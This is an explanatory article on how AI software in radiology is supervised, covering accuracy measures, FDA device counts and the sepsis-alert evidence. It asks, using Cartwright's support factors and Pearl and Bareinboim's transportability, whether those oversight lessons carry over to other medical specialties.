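# When oversight lessons from radiology AI apply to other medical specialties

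## How AI is used and supervised in radiology

Radiology is the branch of medicine that makes and interprets images of the inside of the body, using X-rays, ultrasound, computed tomography (CT, which builds cross-sections from X-rays taken around the patient) and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). A radiologist is a doctor who reads these images and writes a report for the doctor who requested them. Over the past decade, hospitals have added artificial intelligence (AI) to this work. Most of it is software trained on many labelled images to find a particular abnormality, such as a bleed in the brain or a nodule (a small round spot) in the lung. The software makes mistakes, so it needs oversight, which covers everything people do to find, prevent or correct an AI system's errors, before or after those errors affect patients.

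Radiology has far more AI software than any other specialty, and hospitals, regulators and commentators look to it for lessons on how pathologists, dermatologists or ward doctors should supervise theirs. An oversight lesson is a claim that a particular way of supervising AI reduced errors, or failed to, in a particular setting and for a particular reason.

### One chest CT, from request to follow-up

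Suppose a family doctor sees a 60-year-old smoker who has coughed for two months, and requests a chest CT. The request gives the reason for the scan and, if the doctor is careful, the patient's history. A radiologist may review the order and change the scanning protocol. No AI has run yet, but the recorded history can later help a radiologist spot a false AI finding. The 2025 Works in Progress article *AI isn't replacing radiologists* mentions a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding because of the bright streaks they make in the image. A radiologist who knows about the operation has good reason to doubt that label.

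A technologist then runs the scanner. The software that reconstructs the image from the raw measurements may already use AI, and an error there affects everyone who later works from that image. The technologist is the first person who could notice such an error, and can also notice a scan that will cause errors in other software later. Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer of Mosaic Clinical Technologies, gave Knowable Magazine the example of a tool that is wrong on 30 percent of scans if the patient moved. A technologist who sees the blur can repeat the scan.

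The images go to a digital archive that also holds the patient's earlier scans. They are sent in a format called DICOM, which *Three Decades of Food and Drug Administration Authorizations* (Golshani and Joseph, 2026) describes as the universal standard for storing and exchanging medical images across vendors and institutions. The archive then sends a copy to the AI software. The safeguard at this step is a set of routing rules, which someone has to write, that determine which scans go to which program. For example, the developer a2z Radiology AI has US clearance for abdominal CT software in adults aged 22 and older, and a routing rule can prevent the software from analyzing a teenager's scan.

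Software such as qCT Lung could then analyse this scan. Qure.ai announced the product's US clearance in *Qure.ai Adds Two FDA Clearances* (2026). The software helps doctors detect lung nodules 4 to 30 millimetres across, measures them, and describes their texture and calcification. If it marks what looks like an 8-millimetre nodule in the right lung, that spot may be a blood vessel, or the software may have missed a second nodule. Most radiology models detect a single finding or condition in one type of image, according to Works in Progress, so a scan without marks may still be abnormal.

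The main checkpoint is the radiologist's review of the images, along with the AI's marks, the earlier scans and the imaging request. The radiologist can scroll through the slices around a mark, compare them with a scan from two years ago, and then accept the finding, reject it or add another. Reviewing the AI's output for each patient before anyone acts on it is called case-level oversight. This review takes a few minutes and is most of what people mean by "human in the loop" in radiology.

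The family doctor who receives the report has one more chance to catch an error. If the report describes clear lungs in a patient who is losing weight and coughing blood, the doctor should call the radiologist. Such conversations are a substantial part of a radiologist's job. Works in Progress cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which staff radiologists spent only 36 percent of their time interpreting images, though a reader of the article objected that much of the remainder was teaching and interventional procedures, which not every radiologist does. A correct finding can also be reported and then not followed up. Qure.ai says up to half of US lung nodules never receive the recommended follow-up, but the company sells follow-up software and its release gives no source for the figure.

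Months later, a biopsy or repeat scan may show what the spot was, and the department can check the stored image to see whether the radiologist or the AI was right. Doing this across many patients is a form of system-level oversight, in which people control where an AI is used and audit its results without reviewing every case. For example, Kottler tracks how often each radiologist agrees with a tool. If a radiologist accepts its output 99 times in 100 and the tool is right only 95 times, she talks to that radiologist.

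Few hospitals probably monitor their AI tools well. In December 2026 the nonprofit device tester ECRI (2026) announced a contract from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices, to track how AI devices perform in hospitals. One of its vice presidents said that hospitals report no consistent way to know whether their AI tools work as intended. ECRI is recruiting hospitals until March 2027, so the project has no results yet.

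### Four ways to use the software

How much protection the radiologist's reading gives depends on when the software's output appears, and on whether a person reads the scan at all.

In triage, software analyses each scan as it arrives and moves suspected emergencies up the radiologist's worklist. *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* (2025) names bleeding in the brain and clots in the lungs as typical targets. The radiologist still reads every scan, so a patient whose bleed the software misses waits in the ordinary queue. Researchers in breast screening sometimes also use "triage" for arrangements where the software's result determines how many people, if any, read the mammogram. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (2026), a review of thirteen publications, classes these arrangements as AI-led triage.

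When AI is the second reader, the radiologist first reads the scan without it, then looks again with the software's marks on the screen. Many approved products worked this way when *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography* appeared in 2024. "Second reader" can also mean software that replaces one of the two people who read every mammogram in many breast screening programmes. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening* (2025) tested such a scheme on 306,839 mammograms. If the software agreed with the first human reader, its reading counted as the second; if they disagreed, another human read the case. "Independent reader" is the clearer name for this, because nobody checks the software's output itself, and the safeguard is disagreement between two separate readings.

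A concurrent aid shows its marks while the radiologist reads. The European Society of Thoracic Imaging's guide, *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging* (2023), cites several studies of chest CT in which concurrent use took less time than second-reader use, with slightly poorer performance. Concurrent use also shows radiologists the software's answer before they have formed their own, which can lead to automation bias (following a wrong automated suggestion, or missing something because the system did not flag it).

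In autonomous reading, staff act on the AI's output without a clinician first reviewing the case. The FDA holds autonomous systems to a higher standard than assistive ones. The example Works in Progress gives, IDx-DR, is from ophthalmology and screens photographs of the eye for diabetic damage.

Some products fall between these modes. The 2023 guide describes a "first reader" arrangement, where the radiologist checks only what the software has produced, and says no such system was licensed at the time. By December 2026, a2z had European certification for software that detects 182 findings on CT and helps draft the report. The company does not sell the product in the United States, and says the interpreting physician must still review the complete study independently. But a busy radiologist who is given a finished-looking draft may not read the whole scan as closely as before.

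US regulators may grade some devices in the same way. An FDA discussion paper from August 2026, summarised in Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026), proposes to assess the risk of generative AI devices by how independently they act and what happens if someone relies on a wrong output.

### What the accuracy figures mean

Researchers score an AI system by comparing its outputs with a reference standard, the best available determination of the truth. For a lung nodule, that might be a biopsy result or the agreed opinion of two or three experts. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 chest CTs show a lung cancer.

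| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags the scan | 19 | 98 | 117 |
| Software does not flag it | 1 | 882 | 883 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test correctly identifies, here 19 of 20, or 95 percent. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it correctly identifies as disease-free, here 882 of 980, or 90 percent. The radiologist doesn't know who has cancer, so she also needs to know the chance that a flag is right. This is the positive predictive value, here 19 of 117, or about 16 percent. About five in six flags are therefore false alarms, even though sensitivity and specificity are both high. The negative predictive value, the chance that an unflagged scan is free of cancer, is 882 of 883, or 99.9 percent.

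The table also shows how supervising the two kinds of error differs. A radiologist has to look closely at the 117 flagged scans to rule out the false alarms, but someone has to read the other 883 to find the one missed cancer.

Predictive values depend on how common the disease is among the patients tested. If a clinic where 200 of every 1,000 patients have cancer uses the same software, with the same sensitivity and specificity, it gets 190 correct flags and 80 false ones. The positive predictive value rises from 16 to 70 percent. A department that finds most of its software's flags correct has therefore learned something about its patients as well as the software.

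Sensitivity and specificity can also shift between hospitals. Works in Progress reports that performance can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on data from other hospitals. It also reports that 38 percent of the 2024 models whose developers stated the number of test sites were tested on data from only one site.

### Radiology's share of medical AI

The FDA publishes a list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised for sale. *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (IntuitionLabs, 2026) reports 1,614 entries in the update of 4 September 2026. *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) places 1,230 of them, or 76 percent, under radiology, followed by cardiovascular medicine with 154 and neurology with 76. Press reports from early 2026 put radiology at 1,041 of 1,357 devices, a total that *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient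 outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) dates to 5 December 2025. The list has grown since then, but radiology's share has hardly changed. Golshani and Joseph found nine authorisations under pathology and none under psychiatry up to the end of 2025.

Whether radiology's share of new authorisations is shrinking depends on the starting point. Golshani and Joseph see no sustained downward trend over the decade. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, used the same public list and cutoff but report a significant fall, from 85.5 percent in 2020–2022 to 77.5 percent in 2023–2025. Both descriptions are correct because 2020–2022 was the peak. IntuitionLabs counts 135 of the 181 decisions dated in the first half of 2026, or 75 percent, as radiology.

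In these figures, "radiology" is the name of the FDA panel that led the review, and many of the panel's entries don't read images. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Enabled Medical Devices* (2023), an older edition of the FDA's list, includes under that heading whole MRI scanners and ultrasound machines, software that outlines organs for radiotherapy, and software that looks for tooth decay. The number of products whose findings a radiologist checks must be well below 1,230, but none of these counts gives it. Emergency physicians or neurologists may be the ones who act on a triage tool from the radiology panel, as Lee and Youn point out. The FDA also warns on its current page, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, that the list is "not a comprehensive resource".

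Lunde searched trial registries and publications for all 1,357 devices and found only three that researchers had evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

### Radiology as a model for the rest of medicine

As early as 2019, Enrico Coiera of Macquarie University in Sydney wrote in an editorial that radiology's response to AI offered other specialties an important lesson. The lesson concerned attitude. Radiologists had begun to reimagine their work around AI, while primary care was scrambling to catch up with companies that sold AI triage and telemedicine. Ridley's *Radiology is leading by example when it comes to AI* reported the editorial at the time.

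Later writers have treated radiology as an early indicator of other things. Works in Progress wrote in 2025 that radiology should have been the "canary in the coal mine" for jobs if the most extreme predictions about AI and employment were true. Eadicicco's *This job has become the ultimate case study*, written for CNN in February 2026, was also about employment. Knowable Magazine, the same year, called the field a bellwether for the adoption of expert decision-making systems across healthcare. None of them claims that a way of catching AI errors in radiology will also catch them elsewhere, and that claim would need a separate argument.

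Much of the talk about radiologists' jobs goes back to the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. In 2016 he said that "people should stop training radiologists now", because deep learning would do the work better within five to ten years. His forecast has proved wrong about employment. American training programmes in diagnostic radiology offered a record 1,208 positions in 2025, and average pay in the specialty had risen more than 48 percent since 2015, to $520,000. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He was closer to being right about the technology, which now matches or beats radiologists on some tasks. Works in Progress attributes the gap between the technology's abilities and its effect on jobs to weaker performance in hospitals than on benchmarks, reluctant regulators and insurers, and the work radiologists do besides reading scans.

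Trained readers still work alongside nearly all AI software used in radiology. Po-Hao Chen, a radiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, told CNN that much of an algorithm's performance comes from an expert reviewing its output. If he is right, part of the apparent success of AI in radiology is due to good supervision, so the conditions that make that supervision possible matter a great deal.

Several features of reading a chest CT may make AI easier to supervise. The image stays in the archive, so anyone who doubts a finding can check the same evidence the software used. A radiologist can also interpret the image without the software. A biopsy or later scan often reveals an error, and staff can trace it back to the original reading. Any treatment usually begins at least minutes, and often hours, after the software produces its output. The radiologist also mostly works away from the patient, and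 so can review the AI's marks without having to talk to or examine the patient at the same time.

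## What it takes for an oversight lesson to carry over

A hospital learning from radiology might adopt a piece of software, a way of supervising it, or a rule or committee. People call all of these "lessons from radiology", but they carry over for different reasons.

Trained software is rarely reused unchanged in another specialty. A program trained to mark lung nodules on CT can't assess a photograph of a mole, so developers usually take only the model's network design and train it again on images from the new specialty. CheXNet, a 2017 model that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays, uses a general-purpose design called DenseNet-121. *AI in Cytopathology* (Giansanti, 2024), a review of AI in the diagnosis of disease from single cells under a microscope, describes a study in which Kim and colleagues used the same design to detect lung cancer in cell samples, with a sensitivity of 95.9 percent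 and a specificity of 98.2 percent. The design is therefore useful in both specialties, but a model trained on X-rays might still be useless on cells. A trained model can perform worse even on X-rays from another hospital, as did a pneumonia detector described in Works in Progress.

You also can't tell from a program's accuracy how well people supervise it, because supervision depends on the share of its errors they catch. In an invented example, one program makes 100 errors per 1,000 scans and radiologists miss 40 percent of them. A more accurate program makes 50 errors per 1,000 scans, but the radiologists have come to trust it and miss 80 percent. Both leave 40 uncaught errors. Kim and colleagues also found that agreement between observers rose from 0.553 to 0.908, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. That is good if the observers were converging on the right answer, but people who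 all follow the same program will also agree when it is wrong.

Other specialties can adopt radiology's committee oversight without adopting its software. The committee that approves radiology's AI might also approve the alerts on the hospital's wards, or another body might take over the same function (functional transferability), although governance is uneven even within radiology. A committee can decide who reviews AI output and how often, but whether the reviewers catch the errors depends on what they know and what they can see.

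### The bellwether argument

Radiology's early start doesn't by itself give a dermatologist any reason to copy its supervision. *Evidence Set in an Argument* would be a fair description of what is missing, and *Evidence-Based Practice* (2014) recommends supplying it: treat "it will work here" as the conclusion of an argument, and ask what evidence supports each premise. For oversight, the bellwether argument then looks like this:

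1. Radiology adopted AI first.
2. A particular arrangement, such as training radiologists to recognise the software's typical errors, reduced errors there.
3. It did so through a particular mechanism. Trained radiologists, for instance, look again at the parts of the image where the software often goes wrong.
4. The conditions for that mechanism also hold in the target specialty.
5. So the arrangement will reduce errors there too.

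*Making your policy work for you*, a summary of a talk by the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, lists similar assumptions behind the belief that a policy that worked in one place will work more widely. She thinks enthusiastic policy developers often draw this conclusion without checking the assumptions.

The first premise is mostly true. The FDA approved software to mark suspicious areas on mammograms in 1998, and by 2010 American clinicians used it on about 74 percent of mammograms. When Giansanti searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, in July 2024, he found 3,078 papers on AI and radiology, 1,616 on AI and histopathology (the study of tissue) and 101 on AI and cytopathology (the study of cells). However, Works in Progress cites a 2024 estimate that only 48 percent of radiologists used AI in their practice. Radiology also wasn't first in every respect, because ophthalmology had software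 that read images autonomously, IDx-DR, while most radiology software still required a radiologist.

Yee's *Radiology well-positioned to integrate AI, but concerns remain* reports on a review in the New England Journal of Medicine that attributed radiology's early adoption of AI partly to its digital workflow and established ways of storing images. If the review is right, other specialties may have adopted AI later because they lack these things, and effective supervision may depend on some of the same things. Radiology's early start would then be a reason to doubt the fourth premise.

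### Did the supervision reduce errors?

Radiology's share of authorised AI devices and its projected job growth don't show how often radiologists catch their software's errors. Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* calls radiology a bellwether because of its large share of these devices, and expects the number of radiologists to grow by 26 percent or more over three decades. To get an assistive tool authorised, its maker only has to show the FDA that the tool performs as well as those already on the market, according to Works in Progress. Employment depends heavily on how many scans doctors order. In the United States, imaging per 1,000 insured patients rose by 60 percent between 2000 and 2008, when hospitals were replacing film with digital systems that delivered results sooner.

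The clinical trials that Knowable Magazine mentions come from another specialty. An analysis of 43 trials found that AI-assisted colonoscopy reveals more polyps than conventional colonoscopy. This is evidence that the software helps doctors find polyps, but it doesn't show how many of the software's mistakes they caught.

The mammography software of 1998 is a better test of the second premise, and the results were poor. Researchers analysed 430,000 screening mammograms from 200,000 women at 43 American clinics between 1998 and 2002. At the seven clinics that adopted the software, clinicians performed 20 percent more biopsies and found no more cancer than before. They were already doing case-level oversight, since they could dismiss any of the software's marks, but too many false marks still led to biopsies. Other researchers compared the software with a second human reader across ten trials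 and seventeen studies. The software led clinics to call back 10 percent more patients without raising the cancer detection rate, whereas two human readers found more cancers and called back slightly fewer patients. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, stopped paying extra for the software in 2018.

That software was much cruder than today's, and a current product might do better under the same supervision. But anyone who claims that radiology's supervision works needs a similar study with a better result. Nina Kottler talks to radiologists who agree with a tool too often, and she advises training them. Both are sensible candidates for supervision that works, but Knowable Magazine reports no error rates from before and after she introduced either.

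Even if a department measured its uncaught errors and found that they fell after training, the drop could have several explanations. The radiologists may have learned where the software goes wrong. They may have read more slowly for a few weeks because they knew that someone was checking. Or they may have become more suspicious of the software in general, and so would catch more errors but also reject more correct findings. Only the first explanation is the mechanism in the third premise, and the other two would carry over to quite different settings.

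The mammography software did well in early trials and badly in clinics, which shows what can happen when researchers don't know the mechanism behind a result. Works in Progress suggests that doctors defer to software more when treating patients than in experiments. It also mentions a study of 27 mammogram readers in which accuracy on a test set had essentially no correlation with accuracy on live patients. If a research result can fail to hold in a clinic in the same specialty, it needs a good explanation before anyone applies it to a hospital ward.

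### Lessons without a test

Giansanti's review, which draws on 21 earlier reviews of AI in cytopathology, skips these steps. In the part headed "Lessons from Radiology for AI Integration in Cytopathology", each lesson pairs a remark about radiology with a recommendation for cytopathology. One lesson is that AI has improved radiologists' accuracy, so it can reduce false negatives in cytopathology. Another is that AI raises questions of liability in radiology, so cytopathologists should develop clear liability guidelines. A third is that software now helps write radiology reports, so cytopathology should adapt similar software.

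Giansanti cites six works for these lessons. Judging by their titles, they are mostly reviews, along with a viewpoint and a survey of radiologists' knowledge and attitudes. None appears to test a way of supervising AI, so the second premise is missing and there is no result whose mechanism we could look for.

Giansanti writes that radiologists have significant gaps in their knowledge of AI, and concludes that cytopathologists should invest in comprehensive training. Training may well be a good idea for cytopathologists, but radiologists' experience can't show that it works, because they haven't been properly trained themselves. This lack of training extends beyond radiology. In a 2026 American Medical Association survey cited by Knowable Magazine, over a quarter of doctors reported no AI training, and just 11 percent reported a lot of it.

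The review contains some of the material needed to test the fourth premise, but doesn't use it for that. In his introduction, Giansanti explains that cytopathology has been slower than radiology to go digital. A pathologist focuses up and down through a layer of cells, and a scanner needs a great deal of memory to reproduce this. The DICOM standard for microscope slides developed more slowly than the one for scans. Laboratories also vary more in how they prepare and record samples. Any of these differences could matter for oversight. If the AI misjudges a cell that is out of focus in the scanned image, a pathologist looking at the same image may not be able to correct the error without going back to the glass slide. When Giansanti presents the lessons later, he mentions these differences only as obstacles to adoption.

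The review is mainly about getting AI into cytopathology, and its argument about standards is more complete than the others. A common file format lets software from different companies work with the same images, which would plausibly help in any specialty that stores images. The review's most useful evidence about people working with AI comes from cytopathology itself. In a study by Liu and colleagues, an AI system for urine samples cut screening time by 52.3 to 83.2 percent.

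Radiologists borrow lessons in the same way. *Radiology's Voice in the Future of AI*, a 2026 article from the American College of Radiology, says that ophthalmology, dermatology and pathology have already faced many of radiology's problems. It recommends always keeping a radiologist in the loop, and cites IDx-DR as a successful example of software that supports a clinician's judgement. But IDx-DR works without a clinician reading the image, so its success isn't evidence that a clinician should read every image. The article also gives no error rates for the other arrangements it recommends.

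### Support factors

In *Knowing what we are talking about* (2013), Cartwright argues that a policy's result in one place is evidence for a prediction about another only if two further facts hold. The policy must be able to play the same causal role in both places, and a complete set of the support factors it needs must be present for at least some individuals in the new place. A support factor is a local condition that must hold for the policy to have its effect.

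Cartwright's best-known examples come from outside medicine. Smaller classes improved pupils' results in Tennessee, and California then cut its class sizes too. In *Evidence alone is not enough*, Hardie and Cartwright (2012) use the case to show that a state also needs enough space and adequate teachers. A state can discover this by asking how smaller classes worked in Tennessee, which they call horizontal search. Another example is a nutrition programme that gave food and advice to the mothers of badly nourished children. It succeeded in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu but failed in Bangladesh, where other relatives decided who ate what in many households, so advice to the mother often had little effect.

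An oversight lesson from radiology carries over to another specialty only if the conditions it depends on are also present there. Suppose training helped radiologists catch AI errors by teaching them to look again at the places where the software often fails. For that to work, the software has to fail in patterns that can be taught. The radiologist also has to be able to reopen the image, interpret it without the software before treatment starts, and have the authority to overrule the output. A radiology department usually meets all these conditions, so a study done there might not mention them. On a ward, the software's errors might follow teachable patterns and the doctor might have the authority to overrule it, but she might have nothing equivalent to the image to check.

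Having four of five support factors in place may produce no effect at all, just as more classrooms could not make up for California's lack of teachers. But training can have some effect even if all five are present for only some individuals. If two of a ward's ten doctors can interpret a heart tracing unaided, training could help those two catch a program's errors, though the average improvement across the ward would be small.

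### Comparing mechanisms

A hospital that looks for support factors soon faces a problem that the philosopher Daniel Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. To know whether a result from radiology applies on a ward, you need to know how ward doctors deal with AI errors. But if you already knew all about that, you wouldn't need the result from radiology. Two settings also always differ in some way that could matter, so a useful method has to work despite differences. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a discussion of Steel's book *Across the Boundaries*, Trott thinks that many difficulties in research on language models are also about the limits of extrapolation.

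Steel's solution is to compare the mechanism stage by stage, but only at the stages where the two settings are likely to differ. In the training example, the stages are remembering the typical errors, noticing a case where one is likely, looking at the evidence again, seeing that the output is wrong, and overruling it. A dermatologist can probably remember a list of errors as well as a radiologist can, so nobody needs to study that stage again. It is much less certain that she can see from a photograph that the output is wrong, so the hospital should study that stage.

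The comparison can also skip early stages if any difference in them would have to show up later. For example, the hospital could insert 100 known errors into the dermatologists' cases and count how many they overrule. If trained dermatologists overrule no more than untrained ones, the mechanism has failed at some stage, even if the hospital can't tell which. However, this test comes close to repeating the original study, which would put the hospital back in the circle. The problem would be smaller if the hospital needed to test only one doubtful stage, but with a new kind of AI output, nearly all of them may be in doubt.

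### Calculating the effect elsewhere

Sometimes a hospital can also calculate how large an effect to expect. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, define transportability as a licence to transfer causal effects from experiments to a new population that researchers can only observe. They complain that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", and that most writing on the subject lists what could go wrong but seldom states what would have to be true for the transfer to succeed.

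In their first example, a randomised trial in Los Angeles measures the effect of a treatment at each age. People in New York are older on average. If the treatment has the same effect on people of the same age in both cities, the effect in New York is

$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z)$$

Here $x$ is the treatment, $y$ the outcome and $z$ the age group. The term $do(x)$ means that the researchers assign the treatment, so that people who would have chosen it anyway don't distort the result. The asterisk marks New York. The formula takes the Los Angeles result for each age group, weights it by that group's share of New York's population, and adds up the weighted results.

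The same calculation works for oversight. In this invented example, $x$ is training, $y$ is an AI error that the clinician fails to catch, and $z$ is whether the clinician is a novice or an expert. A radiology department finds that training cuts the share of AI errors that go uncaught from 60 to 40 percent among novices, but only from 30 to 28 percent among experts. Experts handle 80 percent of the AI's errors in this department and 20 percent in a clinic that wants to copy the training.

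| | Uncaught before training | Uncaught after training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Experts | 30% | 28% | 2 points |
| Department, 80% experts | 36% | 30.4% | 5.6 points |
| Clinic, 20% experts | 54% | 37.6% | 16.4 points |

The radiology department's average gain is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 20, or 5.6 percentage points, and the clinic's is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 20, or 16.4 points. Training that looks barely worthwhile in radiology would be nearly three times as effective in the clinic. But a large gain doesn't mean that the target has become as safe as the source. After training, the clinic would still miss 37.6 percent of the AI's errors, more than the 36 percent the radiology department missed before training.

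Applying a lesson from radiology to another specialty assumes that novices in both respond to training in the same way. Pearl and Bareinboim show how this kind of assumption can fail even when two groups share a label. In their example, the effect of a treatment depends on age, but people are grouped by language proficiency, which is correlated with age and doesn't itself affect the outcome. New Yorkers at a given level of proficiency may be much older or younger than people in Los Angeles at the same level, so they may respond differently to the treatment. A hospital that relies on job titles could make the same mistake, because a senior dermatologist and a senior radiologist may both count as experts even if one of them started using AI only last month.

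Weighting is also harder when the treatment changes the weighting variable. Suppose the department had grouped cases by how long the clinician spent on them, and training makes clinicians spend longer. The clinic would then need to know how long its own clinicians would spend on each case after training, which it can't learn directly from its current records.

Pearl and Bareinboim draw these assumptions as a selection diagram. Arrows run from causes to effects, and a square points to each variable whose cause may work differently in the two places. In the training example, a square pointing to experience is harmless because the weights adjust for that difference. No square points to uncaught errors, which means we assume that trained novices catch the same share of errors in both places, and that experts do too. The diagram makes this assumption easy to see and argue about. Deciding where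 the squares belong still requires knowledge of both specialties, because data alone often can't show it.

### When there is no image to check

The target might instead be a hospital ward where software predicts which patients will deteriorate within the next twelve hours. If the ward has the same mix of clinicians as the clinic, with 20 percent experts, the formula again gives a gain of 16.4 points. But radiology novices improved because they learned where to look again, and found the answer in the image. Ward doctors can learn that the software often misjudges certain patients, and can examine one of them, but they can't see a deterioration that hasn't happened yet.

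The square in the diagram now points to uncaught errors themselves, so no choice of weights will help. The hospital can't discover this from the calculation alone. If training reduces uncaught errors by only one point for novices and experts alike, the ward gains one point with any mix of staff. Training might even do harm if doctors learn to distrust the software and ignore correct warnings. A count of uncaught errors would not show this harm if it covered only missed deteriorations.

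Adding "has an image to check" as another variable and weighting by that too wouldn't work, because every case in the radiology study had an image. The study has no result for novices without one, so the hospital has nothing to multiply by the new weight. More patients or a longer study in the same department wouldn't provide that result. Bareinboim and Pearl's *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) gives a procedure for deciding from a diagram whether a result can be transported, and includes models in which it can't.

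The hospital could measure the effect of training on its own ward, or look for a better source of evidence than radiology. It may also be able to combine studies, since Pearl and Bareinboim point out that several together can sometimes support a conclusion that none supports alone. For example, a radiology study might show how well clinicians remember a program's typical errors, and a study from another ward might show what doctors do when they doubt a prediction and have no image to consult.

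## Whether the clinician can check the AI's output

A radiologist who doubts an AI's mark on a CT scan can look at the same spot and decide for herself. Verifiability is the extent to which a clinician can check an AI output against evidence available at the time, with less effort than doing the task unaided. The definition includes effort because a check that takes as long as the original task saves no work, and a busy doctor will tend to skip it.

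A system can be verifiable without being accurate. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, imagine a person who sorts images with 80 percent accuracy and gets advice from an AI that is right only 10 percent of the time. If she can always tell when the AI is right, she accepts those answers and works out the rest herself. Her expected accuracy is then

$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.82$$

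so even this poor adviser helps a little. Now suppose the AI is right 90 percent of the time, but she can't check any of its answers. She does better by accepting them all than by working alone, but her review removes none of the AI's errors.

Explainability is different from whether a clinician can check the output. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, describes it broadly as allowing users to understand how the technology arrives at its predictions. A doctor could see every number in a program's calculation and still be unable to tell whether the patient has the disease. But if a program marked a broken rib without giving reasons, the doctor could confirm the break by looking at the scan.

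### Four outputs

When software marks a possible lung nodule on a CT scan, the radiologist can tell in seconds whether it is a nodule or a blood vessel. A vessel continues from slice to slice, while a nodule begins and ends. If she disagrees with the software, she has good reason to overrule it. However, this check doesn't tell her whether a nodule is cancer.

A radiologist can quickly check the spots that the AI marks, but finding a nodule it missed still means reading the whole scan. Fok and Weld describe the same asymmetry in software that solves mazes. If the software draws a valid path to the exit, anyone can see that a path exists, but an invalid path doesn't prove that there is no way out. Detection software in other specialties also makes false alarms easier to check for than missed findings.

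On a pathology slide, the software might outline a region of suspected prostate cancer. The pathologist can check it quickly by zooming in on the glands and cells inside the outline. If she is still unsure, she can order another stain or ask a colleague, which takes longer. Disagreements with the software are harder to interpret than in radiology. A radiologist can refer a doubtful nodule to a pathologist for an answer, but the pathologist's own reading is often the reference standard, and experts disagree about borderline tissue. When she and the software differ, the software may be wrong, or the tissue may be borderline.

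An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through the skin. Cardiologists read the heart's rhythm from it, and some newer software also estimates whether the heart is pumping weakly. A cardiologist can't reliably see weak pumping in the tracing, so she can hardly check the estimate by rereading it. She can check it with an ultrasound of the heart, which shows the pumping directly, but that is the test whose result the software was estimating. If the software reports weak pumping and the tracing looks normal to her, she learns little from the disagreement, because the software is supposed to detect what she can't see.

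The fourth output is a risk score for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. The software recalculates the score from the patient's record every few minutes and alerts staff when it passes a threshold. The doctor can examine the patient, read the vital signs and order blood tests, though some of those tests take days. If the patient looks well, the alert may be false or it may be a correct early warning, and the doctor often can't tell which at the bedside. If she gives antibiotics, they may prevent the sepsis that would have shown the alert was right.

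### Differences within a specialty

These examples become harder to check as they move from radiology to the ward, but other examples would give a different order. Some radiology software, for instance, estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next several years from a mammogram that looks normal. The radiologist can't check that estimate by looking at the mammogram again, because it concerns cancer that hasn't developed yet. Even five years later, one woman's outcome can't show whether her score was right, since some women with a 3 percent risk will develop cancer. Researchers can check the scores across a large group. If the software gives 1,000 women a 3 percent risk, about 30 of them should develop cancer.

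FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document on which programs count as medical devices, contains another example from radiology. Some software estimates from a CT scan how much a narrowed artery restricts blood flow to the heart. A radiologist can see the narrowing but can't measure the flow by eye.

The same document describes ward software whose output a doctor can check in a few seconds. When she prescribes digoxin, a heart drug, the program flags a low potassium level in the patient's record, and she can read the potassium result herself. A hospital would have more reason to try radiology's way of supervising nodule marks on this program than on radiology's own cancer risk scores.

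### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis software is a good test of supervision when clinicians can't easily check the output, because many hospitals use it and researchers have counted its errors. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released its first sepsis model in 2018. Researchers at the University of Michigan compared the model's alerts with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. They found sepsis in 7 percent of these stays (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

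Epic's sepsis prediction model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67 percent), according to a summary by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Its specificity was 83 percent, and only 12 percent of its alerts were correct. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

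Part of the gap came from a disagreement over what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model that hospitals can retrain on their own patients. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations still used the first version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems after they switched to the new version. At each system, the researchers chose the threshold that caught 60 percent of sepsis cases and counted the false alerts.

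Two other evaluations, both in the Boston area, ran the new version silently, so staff never saw the scores. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied 31,951 hospitalisations at the three Tufts hospitals, where the model had not been retrained locally. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, studied 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, where the model had been retrained.

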